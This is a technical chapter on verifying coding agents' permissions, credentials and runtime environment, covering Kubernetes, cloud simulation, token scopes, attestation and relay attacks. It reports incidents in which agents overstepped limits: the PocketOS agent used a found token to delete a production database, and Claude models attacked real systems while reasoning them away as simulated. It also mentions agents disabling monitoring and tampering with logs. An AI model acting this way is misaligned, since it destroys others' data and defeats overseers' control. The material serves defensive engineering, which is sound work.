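The harness has confirmed who the agent is on each remote system. It still has to find out what the agent is allowed to do there, which can be far more than the task needs.

The harness therefore compares the agent's effective permissions with the approved ones to find excess permissions, which the agent has without approval, and missing permissions, which the record lists as approved but the agent lacks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) sets a similar test for agent isolation. Its table covers "both directions of the capability boundary", and a configuration passes only when every row holds.

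A missing permission can lead to harm, even though an agent can't misuse access it doesn't have. An agent that is refused access may look for another way to finish the job, which is how the PocketOS deletion described below began.

The harness checks every approved permission. To find excess ones, it also checks the forbidden permissions in the record and a few very broad ones, and reads the service's own list if there is one. A later section covers whether an excess permission should halt the run.

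### Kubernetes access reviews

An access review is a request that names an action and an object. The cluster applies its authorisation rules and returns the decision without performing the action. `kubectl auth can-i` sends such a request:

```
$ kubectl auth can-i patch deployments.apps/checkout -n shop
yes
$ kubectl auth can-i patch deployments.apps -n shop
no
$ kubectl auth can-i delete deployments.apps/checkout -n shop
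no
$ kubectl auth can-i get secrets -n shop
no
```

The second query leaves out the name, so it covers every deployment in the namespace. The last query needs to be repeated with `list` and `watch`, because they also return the contents of secrets and an account can have either without `get`. The command exits with status 1 both for "no" and for an error such as a lost connection, so a script that reads only the exit status would record an error as a refusal.

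`kubectl auth can-i --list` returns all the rules that the cluster can find for the caller in one namespace. The list may be incomplete because some clusters pass part of the decision to an outside service, which can rule on a single action but can't supply a list. Google's managed clusters do this for permissions that come from Google Cloud's access system, so an account with administrator rights from that system could get a short list that looks harmless. The reply has a field that marks it as incomplete. When that field is set, the harness should not infer anything from a permission's absence.

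An access review also doesn't show what an agent could achieve with a permitted action. The shop's agent isn't allowed to delete `checkout`, but with `patch` it could set the number of running copies to zero. It isn't allowed to read secrets, but it could change `checkout` so that its containers load one.

### Server-side dry runs

After authorisation, Kubernetes applies a second set of rules, called admission control, to the content of a request. A server-side dry run puts a request through both stages and stops before saving the result:

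```
$ kubectl patch deployment checkout -n shop --dry-run=server \
    -p '{"spec":{"replicas":0}}'
deployment.apps/checkout patched (server dry run)
```

The cluster would have let the agent switch `checkout` off, so the platform team adds an admission rule that lets this account change only the value that triggers a restart. The cluster then rejects the dry run above and accepts one that changes only that value. The rule also stops the agent from replacing the deployment's software, which the approval was never meant to allow.

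The `--dry-run=client` option can't replace a server-side dry run because it never submits the change to the server. A server-side dry run can also fail for reasons unrelated to permission. Some clusters send requests to outside programs for approval, and Kubernetes rejects the dry run if such a program may have side effects, so the agent still doesn't know whether it has permission.

The `git push --dry-run` command from the previous section normally succeeds only if the server grants write access to the repository, so it is a useful way to check for that access. But it sends no changes, so it doesn't test the rules that protect particular branches.

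### Cloud policy simulation

AWS's policy simulator takes a role, an action and a resource, and returns `allowed`, `explicitDeny` or `implicitDeny` without calling the service concerned. The shop could use it to check whether the agent that deletes expired snapshots in Ireland may also delete the disaster-recovery copies in the United States. The harness should run the simulation with its own credential, since the agent doesn't need to inspect policies.

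Many policies depend on circumstances such as the request's region or the caller's network address. If the simulation doesn't include a value that a policy needs, the reply lists it as missing, and the harness should record the result as unknown.

The simulator also omits some policies. For a role, it doesn't evaluate policies attached to the resource, so it can miss access that the resource's owner has granted. It also doesn't apply limits specific to one session or organisation-wide restrictions that contain conditions, so it can report that an action is allowed when AWS would refuse it.

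AWS's commands for virtual machines have a `--dry-run` option that always returns an error. The error is `DryRunOperation` if the caller has permission and `UnauthorizedOperation` if not. A script that treats every error as a refusal would never find an excess permission.

On Google Cloud, a program can send a list of permissions to `testIamPermissions` and get back those that the caller has on a given resource. Google intends this method for deciding which buttons to show in an interface and warns that it may fail open, so any unexpected permission in the response needs to be verified.

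### Tokens and their scopes

OAuth is a widely used standard for giving a program limited access to an account. The program gets a token with scopes, which are short labels such as `read` or `repo` that limit what the token can be used for. Under RFC 7662, the standard for token introspection, an authorised program can send a token to the server that issued it and learn whether the token is active and, often, its scopes and expiry time.

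An inactive result is ambiguous because the server must give the same answer for an expired token, an unknown token, and one that the caller isn't allowed to inspect. The server may also omit the scopes or show different scopes to different callers. Even when the list is complete, the service decides what each scope means. The agent may also hold credentials other than the access token. NVIDIA lists refresh tokens, which a program can exchange for new access tokens, among the secrets that agents sometimes need.

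GitHub reports the scopes of its older tokens in a response header, `X-OAuth-Scopes`, on ordinary read requests. The `repo` scope gives read and write access to every repository the account can use, including private ones. The header doesn't show how many repositories that is, so the harness also has to list them. GitHub doesn't send the header for its newer, fine-grained tokens, so a check that treats a missing header as "no scopes" would pass a token with wide access.

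None of these replies covers automated jobs. If a push starts a release job that has its own production credentials, the agent can affect production even though its own token lists no production permissions.

### Why deletion is never a test

The harness must not test permission to delete by deleting something, because the target will be lost if the permission exists. Deleting a scratch object made for the test may be safer, but it shows only that the agent may delete that one object, and it assumes that the agent is in the right account, cluster and namespace. A deletion can also remove more than its immediate target, as when deleting a Kubernetes namespace deletes everything in it.

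In Kubernetes, an access review shows whether the agent can delete a type of object without risking a deletion. Requesting the deletion of an object that doesn't exist gives the same information, because Kubernetes checks permission first and replies "forbidden" to a caller without permission and "not found" to one with it. But if a bug leaves the invented name empty, the request can apply to every object of that type. If a service has no way to query permissions, they remain unknown until someone reads the policy.

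### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6 running in the coding tool Cursor, was doing a routine task in the staging environment. PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

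The agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, a storage disk at the hosting company Railway. It looked for a token that would let it do this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains through Railway's command-line tool, but it could also delete volumes. The agent sent one request, with no confirmation step, and deleted the production data in nine seconds.

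The volume's backups disappeared with it, and the newest remaining copy was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived at rental companies that could no longer see their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Writing for Railway, Abdelwahab confirms in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. The token was account-scoped, the broadest type Railway offers, and gave access to everything in the account.

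The two accounts disagree about whether a safer token was available. Crane writes that Railway's tokens had no limits by operation, environment or resource, so each was "effectively root". Abdelwahab replies that Railway already had tokens for a single workspace or project, and that project tokens could be limited to one environment, though the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Both may be partly right, since Abdelwahab's list includes no token that can only manage domains. If the domains belonged to the production environment, even a token limited to that environment might have been able to delete its volume.

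Secondary reports describe the credential differently. Jacobs writes in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* that the agent "was allowed to operate with production-level access", which suggests that someone chose to give it that access. Crane and Abdelwahab report no such decision, and both say the agent found the token and used it.

Railway later recovered the data, according to both sides in Leib's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026). According to Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), customers now have 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through the API, as they already did for deletions made on the website.

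The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. The project's rules prohibited guessing, and they prohibited running destructive commands unless asked. ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, based on an interview with Crane, warns that an agent's explanation can be fluent but unconnected to what caused its behaviour, and recommends using session logs instead. Crane knew why the token existed, so the account of its origin doesn't rely on the agent's explanation.

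Two preflight checks could have prevented this. A test of the agent's approved permissions in staging would have failed if the credential mismatch already existed at startup. A search for credentials missing from the record could have found the domain token. Checking only the staging credential's identity and permissions would not have revealed the token.

### Credentials that nobody assigned

An agent can use any credential it can reach, including those that belong to others. McDaniel (2026) points out in *AI Insider Threat* that keys in settings files, logs and command-line sessions can let an agent act as someone else, even if its own identity is carefully limited. Credentials are also common in mounted files, Git's saved passwords and the cloud metadata service.

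Agents also store credentials in places of their own. Claude Code saves user-approved commands in local settings files, and these commands can include passwords. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports that the security company Apiiro searched public repositories and found 1,122 secrets in these files and another 1,160 in shared settings, Git history and chat transcripts.

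An agent must avoid leaking credentials while looking for them. In the November 2026 case, the coding assistant that leaked passwords while looking for its configuration file also exposed tokens for a personnel system. According to Udinmwen, it had read entire configuration files across ten sessions. The article presents this as the agent's own confession, so the details need the same caution as the PocketOS agent's explanation. This kind of leak is common enough, though. Docker describes agents that open a project's `.env` file only to learn a key's name, which puts the live key into the model's context. The key can then end up in a test file or a commit.

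An inventory needs names and places but no values. These two commands print the names of environment variables, and the paths of files that contain some common types of secret:

```
env -0 | cut -z -d= -f1 | tr '\0' '\n'
grep -rlE 'ghp_[A-Za-z0-9]{36}|AKIA[A-Z0-9]{16}|PRIVATE KEY' "$HOME" /work
```

The simpler `env | cut -d= -f1` is unsafe because `cut` prints any line without an equals sign in full, which would expose most of a private key stored over several lines. In the second command, the `-l` option makes `grep` print only file names. The harness should also keep error messages, since it's unknown whether a folder that `grep` couldn't open contains a match.

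Pattern searches miss tokens that look like ordinary identifiers, and file name searches miss secrets in unexpected files, such as the one at PocketOS. Starting from an image that contains only the files the task needs is more reliable than searching a developer's home directory.

The harness should take similar care with the metadata service, requesting only the names of roles or service accounts and comparing them with the record. On AWS, a request for `iam/security-credentials/` returns only the name of the machine's role, but a request with that name added to the path returns working keys. On Google Cloud, one path lists the attached service accounts and another returns a token.

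The harness doesn't need to determine what an unassigned credential can do before reporting it as a mismatch. The operator should remove the credential from the runtime and tell its owner, who can decide whether to revoke it.

### Mandate and authority

An agent can also have excess permissions for months without causing harm. Salomon, Shaked and Noga (2026), in *The Vulnerability With No CVE*, argue that security teams should treat this as a vulnerability in its own right, even if every product involved works as documented. (A CVE is a public identifier for a flaw in a particular product.)

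The paper compares an agent's mandate with its effective authority. The mandate is what instructions, tickets, policies and approved exceptions show the agent may do. Effective authority is what the agent can cause, given its combined tools, credentials, network access and enforced controls. It is broader than effective permissions, which come from credentials alone, and would include a release job triggered by the agent's push.

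In the paper's main case, three developers on one team had turned off the approval prompts for their coding agents, and their development environments contained credentials for production databases. During ordinary debugging, two of the agents issued `DROP TABLE` commands on production systems. Each table was a temporary one that the developer had just created and meant to rebuild. A review found that the actions were authorised, and no production data was lost.

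No control distinguished a scratch table from a critical one before the command ran. The team would have found nothing to fix if it had looked only at the two events. A detection rule for `DROP TABLE` might catch the next `DROP TABLE` but would miss a different destructive command. Salomon and colleagues propose read-only access to production by default, temporary extra rights when a task needs them, and a separate approval before changes to the structure of a production database. They would close the case only after retesting every affected setup.

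Database ownership can limit which tables an agent can drop. In PostgreSQL, only a table's owner, the owner of its schema (the named group of tables that contains it), or a superuser can drop it. An agent with its own login and schema could therefore drop its scratch tables but not the customers' orders. PostgreSQL has no separate permission for dropping a table, so an ordinary privilege query won't show whether the agent can do it, and the harness has to check ownership instead.

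All three of the paper's authors work for Bluebear Security, which sells security technology for coding agents. The records behind the case are confidential, and the paper, which describes itself as a position paper, doesn't estimate how common such gaps are. It proposes experiments, including one on whether reducing authority prevents more kinds of risky action than a rule against one command, but reports no results. The case still shows why a preflight check should report excess permissions even if they have never caused an incident.

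### A token that can write to every repository

The shop's agent needs to push to one repository, `shop/checkout-config`. Suppose the Git server runs GitHub's self-hosted edition and the record now includes the ID of the agent's Git account. The harness runs these queries from the runtime, with the agent's token.

| Query | Result | Approved | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account behind the token | ID `3307` (`restart-agent`) | The same | Match |
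| Repository at the push address | ID `48213377` | The same | Match |
| Dry-run push to `shop/checkout-config` | Accepted | Push | Match |
| Reported scopes | `repo` | One repository | **Mismatch** |
| Repositories that the account can write to | 212 | 1 | **Mismatch** |
| Dry-run push to `shop/checkout-config-prod` | Accepted | None | **Mismatch** |
| Dry-run push to `platform/agent-approvals` | Accepted | None | **Mismatch** |

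The token passes every identity check and grants the access the job needs, so a harness that stopped after the third row would have started the agent. The last row is the most serious because that repository holds the agent's approved-context record.

`restart-agent` has too much access because someone added it to the engineering team, which can write to all 212 of the company's repositories, and gave it an older type of token that covers everything the account can use. The platform team removes the account from the engineering team, gives it access to the one repository, and replaces the token with a fine-grained one for that repository. It also revokes the old token, since a copy may remain in another runtime.

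The server returns no scopes header for the new token, so the harness can't check the token by repeating the fourth query. It repeats the dry-run pushes instead. The server accepts the push to `shop/checkout-config` and refuses the other two. These pushes don't test the other 209 repositories, so an administrator also reads the token's settings on the server and confirms that they list only `shop/checkout-config`.

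## What cannot be established from inside

Most of the checks so far rely on results that come out of the runtime. When the harness runs `kubectl auth whoami`, a program in the runtime prints the answer, and a faulty or altered program could print a different one. The argument that this limits every inside check has three premises:

1. Every observation from inside the runtime depends on the runtime's own programs, name resolver, certificate store or network path.
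2. A fault in one of these, or a system that someone has placed in between, can change an observation and leave it looking normal.
3. Nothing inside the runtime can reliably detect such a change, because any program that looks for it depends on the same parts.

If all three hold, an inside check can't certify the environment by itself.

The harness can depend less on the runtime by bringing its own copy of `curl` and its own list of certificate authorities, and by connecting to numeric addresses. The operating system and the network still handle every request. The agent will use the runtime's ordinary tools, so a probe that uses only the harness's own tools can miss a fault that affects the agent. The harness should run the probe with both sets of tools and investigate any difference.

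Whether a changed observation looks normal depends on the cause. Most faults produce an error or a wrong value. For example, a broken name resolver cannot return the staging cluster's UID. Copies are the main exception, because a restored cluster or database has the expected identifiers even when no one intends to deceive. Someone who controls the runtime can make it return any value, including the identifiers in the approved-context record, which are not secret.

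The third premise is the easiest to challenge because an outside service can sign its answer and the harness can verify the signature on its own machine.

### Signed answers with a fresh random value

Microsoft's *instance metadata service* explains that a program on any Azure virtual machine can send a ten-digit value to the metadata address and get back a signed document. The document contains that value, the machine's ID, its subscription ID, and the document's creation and expiry times. In Microsoft's example, the document expires after five seconds.

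The harness would choose the value at random and have the runtime request the document. The harness itself would then verify the signature, the value and the expiry time. It must also compare the two IDs with the record. Aembit's *Edge API authentication with Azure Instance Metadata Service*, the manual for an access-control product, warns that a wrong ID fails the check "even though the signature is valid".

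A correct document proves that someone with Azure's signing key produced it after the harness chose the random value, so it can't be an old recording. But the facts in it may be older than that value. *RFC 9334*, a general architecture for attestation, notes that a random value can't show how long before the signature a fact arose.

Every TLS 1.3 connection includes a similar exchange. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* that the server signs a record of the handshake, which includes new key material from both sides. But the runtime's software normally verifies that signature, so the harness learns only what this software reports. A signed document is better evidence because the harness can verify it directly.

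#### Relayed answers

A valid signature on a fresh value can still come from the wrong machine. Parno calls this a cuckoo attack in *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform*. The paper concerns the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that signs a report of the software a computer has loaded. Malware on the user's computer forwards the fresh value to a second computer, which the attacker owns and which runs approved software. The second computer's TPM signs a truthful report about that computer, and the malware presents it as a report about the user's.

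Parno formalizes the problem in logic and traces it to the axiom that if a computer reports having a certain chip, the chip is there. With that axiom, the model implies that the user's computer is both trusted and untrusted. The contradiction goes away if the user learns which chip is in the computer from a direct hardware connection or a trusted person. For an agent, the platform team's inventory can replace that person by listing the approved virtual machine's ID. A relay from any other machine then fails, but one from the approved machine would still succeed.

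Cutting the network connection doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker with physical control of the second chip can extract its key and give it to the malware in advance. The relay's delay is also hard to distinguish from normal variation in timing. Parno calculates that light could circle the earth about four times while an average TPM computes one signature. *Catching the Cuckoo* (2011) nevertheless presents a timing protocol that detects one kind of relay.

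Relays can also expose the data a client sends. Gu and colleagues describe an attacker who receives a client's confidential request, reads it, and passes it to the genuine service. The client gets the correct result, so it has no reason to suspect an attack.

#### Other routes and credentials

A signed answer covers only the route and the credential that the harness used. No remote service can confirm that the runtime lacks a second credential or another path to the internet. The signer may also be wrong. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes that outside services sign the facts an agent needs before a risky action, with a random identifier and an expiry time. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that a signature shows who signed a fact, not that the fact is true.

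The third premise therefore doesn't hold for facts that a signed answer can establish, such as which subscription a virtual machine belongs to. Signed answers don't help show that something is absent, because anything on the network path can make a probe fail.

### A company proxy that re-signs all traffic

Suppose the shop's company starts sending all outbound TLS traffic through the kind of decrypting proxy described earlier. The runtime no longer receives any outside server's certificate and depends on the proxy to verify it. If someone has turned off that verification, the proxy can connect to an impostor and still present the runtime with a valid certificate for `git.example.net`.

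Connections through the proxy may also succeed with one tool in the runtime and fail with another. According to LocalStack's *Custom TLS certificates*, operators behind such a proxy have to install its certificate in the system's store and configure `curl`, Node.js and Python's `requests` library to use it. If they miss `curl`, a probe with it can fail even though a Python program connects.

The proxy can also change any reply that isn't itself signed, including AWS's reply to `GetCallerIdentity`. It can read and forward a signed reply but can't change it unnoticed.

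The team can add the fingerprint of the company's certificate authority to the record, so that the harness can distinguish the approved proxy from an unknown one. The team needs the proxy's logs and settings to learn which servers the proxy reached and whether it verified their certificates.

### A faithful mock of a cloud interface

LocalStack is a program that imitates AWS so that developers can test software without using the real service. An agent that mistakes LocalStack for AWS may report work on AWS that it never did. Mistaking AWS for LocalStack is more dangerous, because the agent may delete real resources that it believes are disposable.

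The mock can return a convincing account number. According to LocalStack's page on credentials, LocalStack uses a 12-digit access key ID as the account number and ignores the secret key. If someone set the key ID to `111122223333`, the shop's approved account, a check of the account number alone would pass. The role ID would probably differ from the one in the record, unless someone had built a mock to return it.

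LocalStack guards against the more likely accident, in which a runtime with real AWS keys connects to the mock. By default, it rejects keys in AWS's format and reports account `000000000000`, which the harness would record as a mismatch. Developers can turn this off to make the mock behave more like AWS.

Requests can reach the mock in two ways, and different checks reveal them.

An agent cannot tell from a domain name alone whether it is reaching AWS or a mock. LocalStack's *Transparent Endpoint Injection* describes a name server that directs `amazonaws.com` and its subdomains to LocalStack's mock of AWS. A client that verifies certificates then reports an error, because the mock has no valid certificate for Amazon's names. But LocalStack turns verification off automatically in some settings, and its manual includes instructions for turning it off in others.

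According to AWS's *Service-specific endpoints*, the environment variable `AWS_ENDPOINT_URL` sends all AWS requests to another address. Certificate verification may not detect this, because an AWS mock such as LocalStack has valid certificates for its own domain, according to LocalStack's *HTTPS/TLS Support*. The harness also has to compare the host name.

An endpoint setting can apply to only one service. If `AWS_ENDPOINT_URL_STS` points to a mock, the identity query goes there while a command to delete database snapshots goes to real AWS. Some older AWS libraries, including the first versions for Java and Go, don't support these settings. A test with the command-line tool could then reach the mock while a Java program using the older library in the same runtime changes real resources.

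AWS provides a setting that makes its tools ignore configured endpoints. The harness can run the query with and without it, and a different answer shows that a redirect is in place. An address given in a program's code or on the command line still takes priority, so this test doesn't cover every program.

The harness can run AWS's *get-access-key-info* from its own machine to find which account owns an access key ID, without handling the secret key. Even if the key belongs to the approved account, the agent's requests may still go to the mock. To test where they go, the harness can put a random value in a label in the approved AWS account and check whether the agent's requests return it, as in the database check. A mock won't have the value unless it forwards requests to AWS.

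### Accident and deception

Checks from inside the runtime provide strong evidence against accidental misconfiguration. A leftover credentials file or a missing firewall rule won't change to match the approved-context record, and several independent identifiers are unlikely to match it by chance. All four Anthropic incidents began with accidental misconfigurations, and suitable probes could have found the open paths.

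Checks run from inside the runtime are weak evidence when someone who controls the runtime or its network path wants them to pass. That person can record the correct responses in the approved environment and replay them elsewhere, or forward the harness's queries to the approved environment. Adding more probes helps little, because the same person can prepare responses to those too. Parno points out that looking for malware with tools the malware can control is circular.

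Most teams mainly need to catch accidents, and for them probes run from inside the runtime are worthwhile even without special hardware. A team that doesn't trust the machine's operator needs evidence the operator can't forge, which attestation is meant to provide.

### How attestation works

An attestation is a signed statement, rooted in hardware or a trusted service, about what is running and where. Hardware attestation usually has four steps:

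1. **Measurement.** Before each program in the startup sequence runs, the previous one computes a hash of it, a short value that changes if the program changes. In an example from RFC 9334, code in read-only memory measures the program that loads the operating system, which in turn measures the operating system's core.
2. **Signature.** The verifier, a separate program on a trusted machine, sends a random value. The hardware signs it together with the measurements, using a key that the manufacturer has certified.
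3. **Comparison.** The verifier checks the signature and the random value, then compares the measurements with reference values for the approved software.
4. **Decision.** The verifier reports its result to whoever has to decide, in this case the harness, which applies its own policy.

The method can also cover a program that supervises an agent. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026), that program's source code is public, so the verifier can compute the expected measurement independently. The signed document also contains a hash of the program's input and output. A match shows that this exact program produced this output from this input.

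These measurements describe the software at startup. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi et al., 2026) notes that attestation doesn't prove that measured software remains uncompromised.

Attackers can sometimes forge hardware attestations too. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes two attacks disclosed in 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which an attacker places a device between a server's memory modules and their slots. On some Intel systems, the attacker can then extract the key that signs attestations. Because the attacks require physical access, Sakurai proposes that organisations sign the unique ID of every processor they manage, so that a verifier can tell whether a machine belongs to a trusted data centre. In prototype tests, the extra check took about five milliseconds on Intel hardware.

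#### Why attestation doesn't identify the approved account

Suppose the shop starts two runtimes from the same image on the same type of processor, and the platform then gives one a staging credential and the other a production credential. Their measurements are identical because the credentials arrived after the measurement. Even if the hardware measured the credential file, that would not show what the credential allows, because the cloud provider decides this and can change it without touching the runtime. No measurement can establish which account the team approved, because that decision is only in the approved-context record.

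RFC 9334 gives a similar example of a company that uses attestation to control access to its network. The company may want to admit only the laptops it owns, not every healthy laptop from a given manufacturer.

Azure's signed document comes closer because it includes the ID of the subscription the virtual machine belongs to, but a leftover credential on the machine could give the agent access to a different subscription.

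### Agent Trust Infrastructure

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) proposes applying attestation to the agent itself, so that an organisation can check another organisation's agent before accepting its request. The agent's own organisation issues an identity token that lists the agent's approved model, its approved tools and a hash of its system prompt (its standing instructions). Each request carries a signed report of what the agent is running now, and the receiver compares this report with the token.

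Nguyen and Husain tested the design in a simulation with eight organisations. Across the 11 attacks run in every configuration, the full set of defences raised the share stopped from 40% to 80%. Comparing models let the system stop every attack that swapped in a different model. It stopped none of these without the comparison, because the substitute did its job and nothing in its behaviour revealed the change.

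These results don't extend to the agent's environment. Nguyen and Husain state that they do not measure program files, containers or the host machine. Their simulation used simple comparisons within a single process, with no signed reports. Their released software package does use signed reports, but the agent's own host generates them, so a compromised host could falsify them undetected. The shop's agent would pass all three comparisons even in a runtime connected to production, because its model, tools and prompt would be the approved ones.

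### Combining the inside and outside views

Some facts about the environment appear only in records that network teams and cloud providers keep outside the runtime. Other facts depend on settings inside the runtime that those records don't include.

| Question | Outside view | What only the inside view shows |
|---|---|---|
| What traffic may leave? | Firewall and proxy rules, including forgotten exceptions | Whether the rules work for this runtime, with the agent's own tools |
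| What traffic did leave? | Flow logs, which list connections across the network | Which program and setting caused a connection |
| Which principal made a request? | The cloud provider's audit log | Which credential each tool chooses, and which others are within reach |
| Where do commands go? | Logs of the approved systems, which show whether a request arrived | Endpoint variables, merged kubeconfig files and Git's rewriting rules |
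| Which machine is this? | The provider's inventory | The machine ID that the runtime receives |

The cloud console, for example, shows the role attached to the virtual machine but not a leftover credentials file that overrides it.

The two views need a shared identifier, or the team may compare records from different machines. For example, Microsoft's advice on failed metadata requests has the user find the network card the machine uses for those requests, then compare its hardware address with the one Azure lists for the machine's primary card. SPIRL's *Azure IMDS*, the manual for a workload-identity product, describes an automated version in which a server verifies the signed document and can then query Azure for more details about that machine.

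For a cloud account, the harness can make a harmless request from the runtime under a session name it has never used, then look for that name in the provider's audit log. An entry shows that the request reached the real provider and which principal made it. Audit logs can take several minutes to update, so a missing entry is inconclusive at first.

The agent must not be able to edit the outside records. Abdollahi and colleagues report that audits of recent incidents found agents that had disabled monitoring and tampered with logs. Their design puts the network rules and the log in a second virtual machine, which handles all the agent's network and file requests.

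Outside records can also have gaps. AWS's flow logs, for example, leave out requests to the metadata address and lookups through Amazon's own name server. A runtime could send data out through those lookups without it appearing in the flow log, so the team still needs the DNS probe from inside the runtime and the log of the test endpoint's name server.

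## Whether the model or fixed code should judge the evidence

After the probes run, either fixed code or a language model can decide whether the results match the approved-context record. Fixed code is ordinary software that compares each result with an expected value. A model would instead read the results and judge whether they describe the approved environment.

The main argument for fixed code is that its answer doesn't depend on the agent's goal or how long the agent has been pursuing it. If the record lists the cluster's UID as `7c1f0e52` and the cluster returns `e94b7d30`, the comparison fails, and no other text in the runtime can change that. A model can look for an explanation and may find a good one, such as a note in the runtime saying that the platform team rebuilt the staging cluster on Monday. That would account for a new UID, but the same note could be in a runtime that points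 to production, and a model that accepted it would let the agent start there.

The main argument for using a model is that it may detect a problem nobody thought to list. Suppose every value in the shop's record matches, but the description of `checkout` includes the label `live-traffic-until: friday` because engineers have sent some real customers to staging during a repair, and a restart would interrupt them. Fixed code would let the agent start because no field in the record covers this, but a model that read the description might flag it.

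How much weight each argument deserves depends on how well models read this kind of evidence in practice.

### How Mythos 5 read the evidence

Anthropic studied this after Claude models attacked real systems in exercises that should have had no internet access. The researchers read the models' written reasoning, paused transcripts to ask the models follow-up questions, and edited the text before chosen points and reran the models from there. They relied heavily on language models to classify the results, so they trust comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage.

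In one experiment, separate instances of Mythos 5 were each shown a single tool output from Mythos 5's run and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. Their answers were then compared with the model's reasoning during the run. The same was done for the internal research model, but only for the period when it was debating whether the internet was real.

| Tool outputs | Claude Mythos 5 | Internal research model |
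|---|---|---|
| Judged real when shown alone | 79% | 66% |
| Judged real during the run | About 1% | 31% |
| Judged simulated during the run | 72% | 38% |
| Neither | 27% | 31% |

Mythos 5 could apparently recognise the evidence but interpreted it differently during a task. Part of the gap may arise because the separate instances had to answer a direct question, which the model in the run could ignore, and because they hadn't seen the false statement in the prompt that there was no internet access. Anthropic gives no matching figure for outputs from simulated systems, so it's unclear how often a separate instance would mistake a simulation for the real internet.

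Other results from the same run are harder to explain innocently. When Mythos 5 ran into the bot protection on PyPI's registration page, it wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet". At its next action, it reasoned that uploading a malicious package to the real PyPI would be wrong, then decided it was fairly confident the internet was simulated.

The researchers also paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The model was on the real internet throughout. Shortly after it committed to uploading the package, it acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems in about 88% of answers. That figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package. It then rose to about 40% after the harness replaced older parts of the conversation with a summary for the second time.

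Questioning the model often made its judgement worse. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When the researchers asked why it was proceeding anyway, it called the 5% a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2%. In 56% of the cases where it had admitted some possibility of harm, it retreated to certainty that everything was simulated. It stopped or reduced its actions in only 7% of them.

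#### Evidence that changed the reasoning but not the actions

The researchers then strengthened the evidence by adding details such as genuine certificate information to the preceding output, and reran the model from just before it committed to the upload. The share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%. In one replay it wrote, "looks like the real index… or a very complete simulation… proceeding regardless".

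The researchers got much better results by adding one unambiguous line to the previous tool output, stating that the host was live on the public internet and not an emulated service. The model then never continued with the original upload route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

This result suggests that if a probe has reached the test endpoint, the harness should tell the agent that the runtime has internet access, instead of passing on certificates and response times for the agent to interpret. But the harness still has to stop the run itself, because a model that gives up one route may look for another.

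Reminders about scope also lose their effect, as the first section described. After one further turn of its own, Mythos 5 stopped in only 55% of replays. Anthropic suspects this tendency to keep going contributed to the biased reading of new evidence, and found the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 and research-model incidents.

### A model that tested its surroundings

Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether its environment was real. The internal research model did, so its case is a better test of whether a careful model could serve as a preflight check.

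After losing its target, the research model spent roughly 50,000 tokens (word fragments) running experiments and discussing the results. Some evidence correctly pointed to the real internet, such as genuine security certificates from well-known providers. But a public storage folder that the model expected to find was missing, and one reply came back in 0.155 seconds, which it considered too fast for a real round trip through its proxy. The model concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet.

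When the researchers replayed the debate, the model reached the same mistaken conclusion 75% of the time. When asked afterwards whether its reasoning had been biased, it at least partly agreed in every answer, but changed its conclusion in only 28% of them.

The model was approved to run only without internet access, so a fixed check would have needed just one of its observations, the verified connection to a well-known public service. That connection contradicts the approved context regardless of a missing storage folder or the speed of a reply. The model instead weighed all the evidence together and let weak signs of a simulation offset a strong sign of the real internet.

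The model's stated intentions offered little protection. In 225 of 300 answers, it said it would not proceed if it knew its target was real. In 210 of those 225, it carried on anyway, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing its plan. When the researchers showed it only unambiguous evidence that its targets were real, it never attacked them but always began looking for other targets that might be simulated.

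Anthropic also applied tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated, the translation contained a signal that the environment was real. These translations can contain made-up content, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence. If the result is right, anyone judging the environment from the agent's written reasoning would miss some of the agent's doubts.

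### Real targets and permitted targets

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked despite reading the facts correctly. When asked whether the company it had found was real, it answered yes 89% of the time and never no. On average, it gave a 47% chance that the organisers had arranged the real company's participation, and only a 25% chance that the company was not involved in the exercise. In replays of key moments, the question of ownership or permission came up in its reasoning only 1.5% of the time.

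In the edited replays described in the first section, notices about permission worked, but evidence that the company was real did not. The notice on the company's site was especially effective against harmful actions, cutting writes, scans and attempts to bypass logins from about 21% of replays to 2%. Most of the remaining activity was reading.

The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 never described its environment as simulated. It treated the third party's machines as part of the exercise, and when asked what gave it authority over them, it always cited the exercise.

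So better evidence about the environment would not have been enough for either model. Fixed code can't work out from first principles who has authority over a server, but it can check whether the server is on the approved list and refuse if it isn't.

### Newer Claude models

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on replays of the incidents and new simulated tasks. The first two rows of the table show how often each model declined to take the next harmful step. The last two rows come from tasks that no model could complete within its limits.

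| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declined, in a replay of the Mythos 5 run | About 23% | 100% | About 85% |
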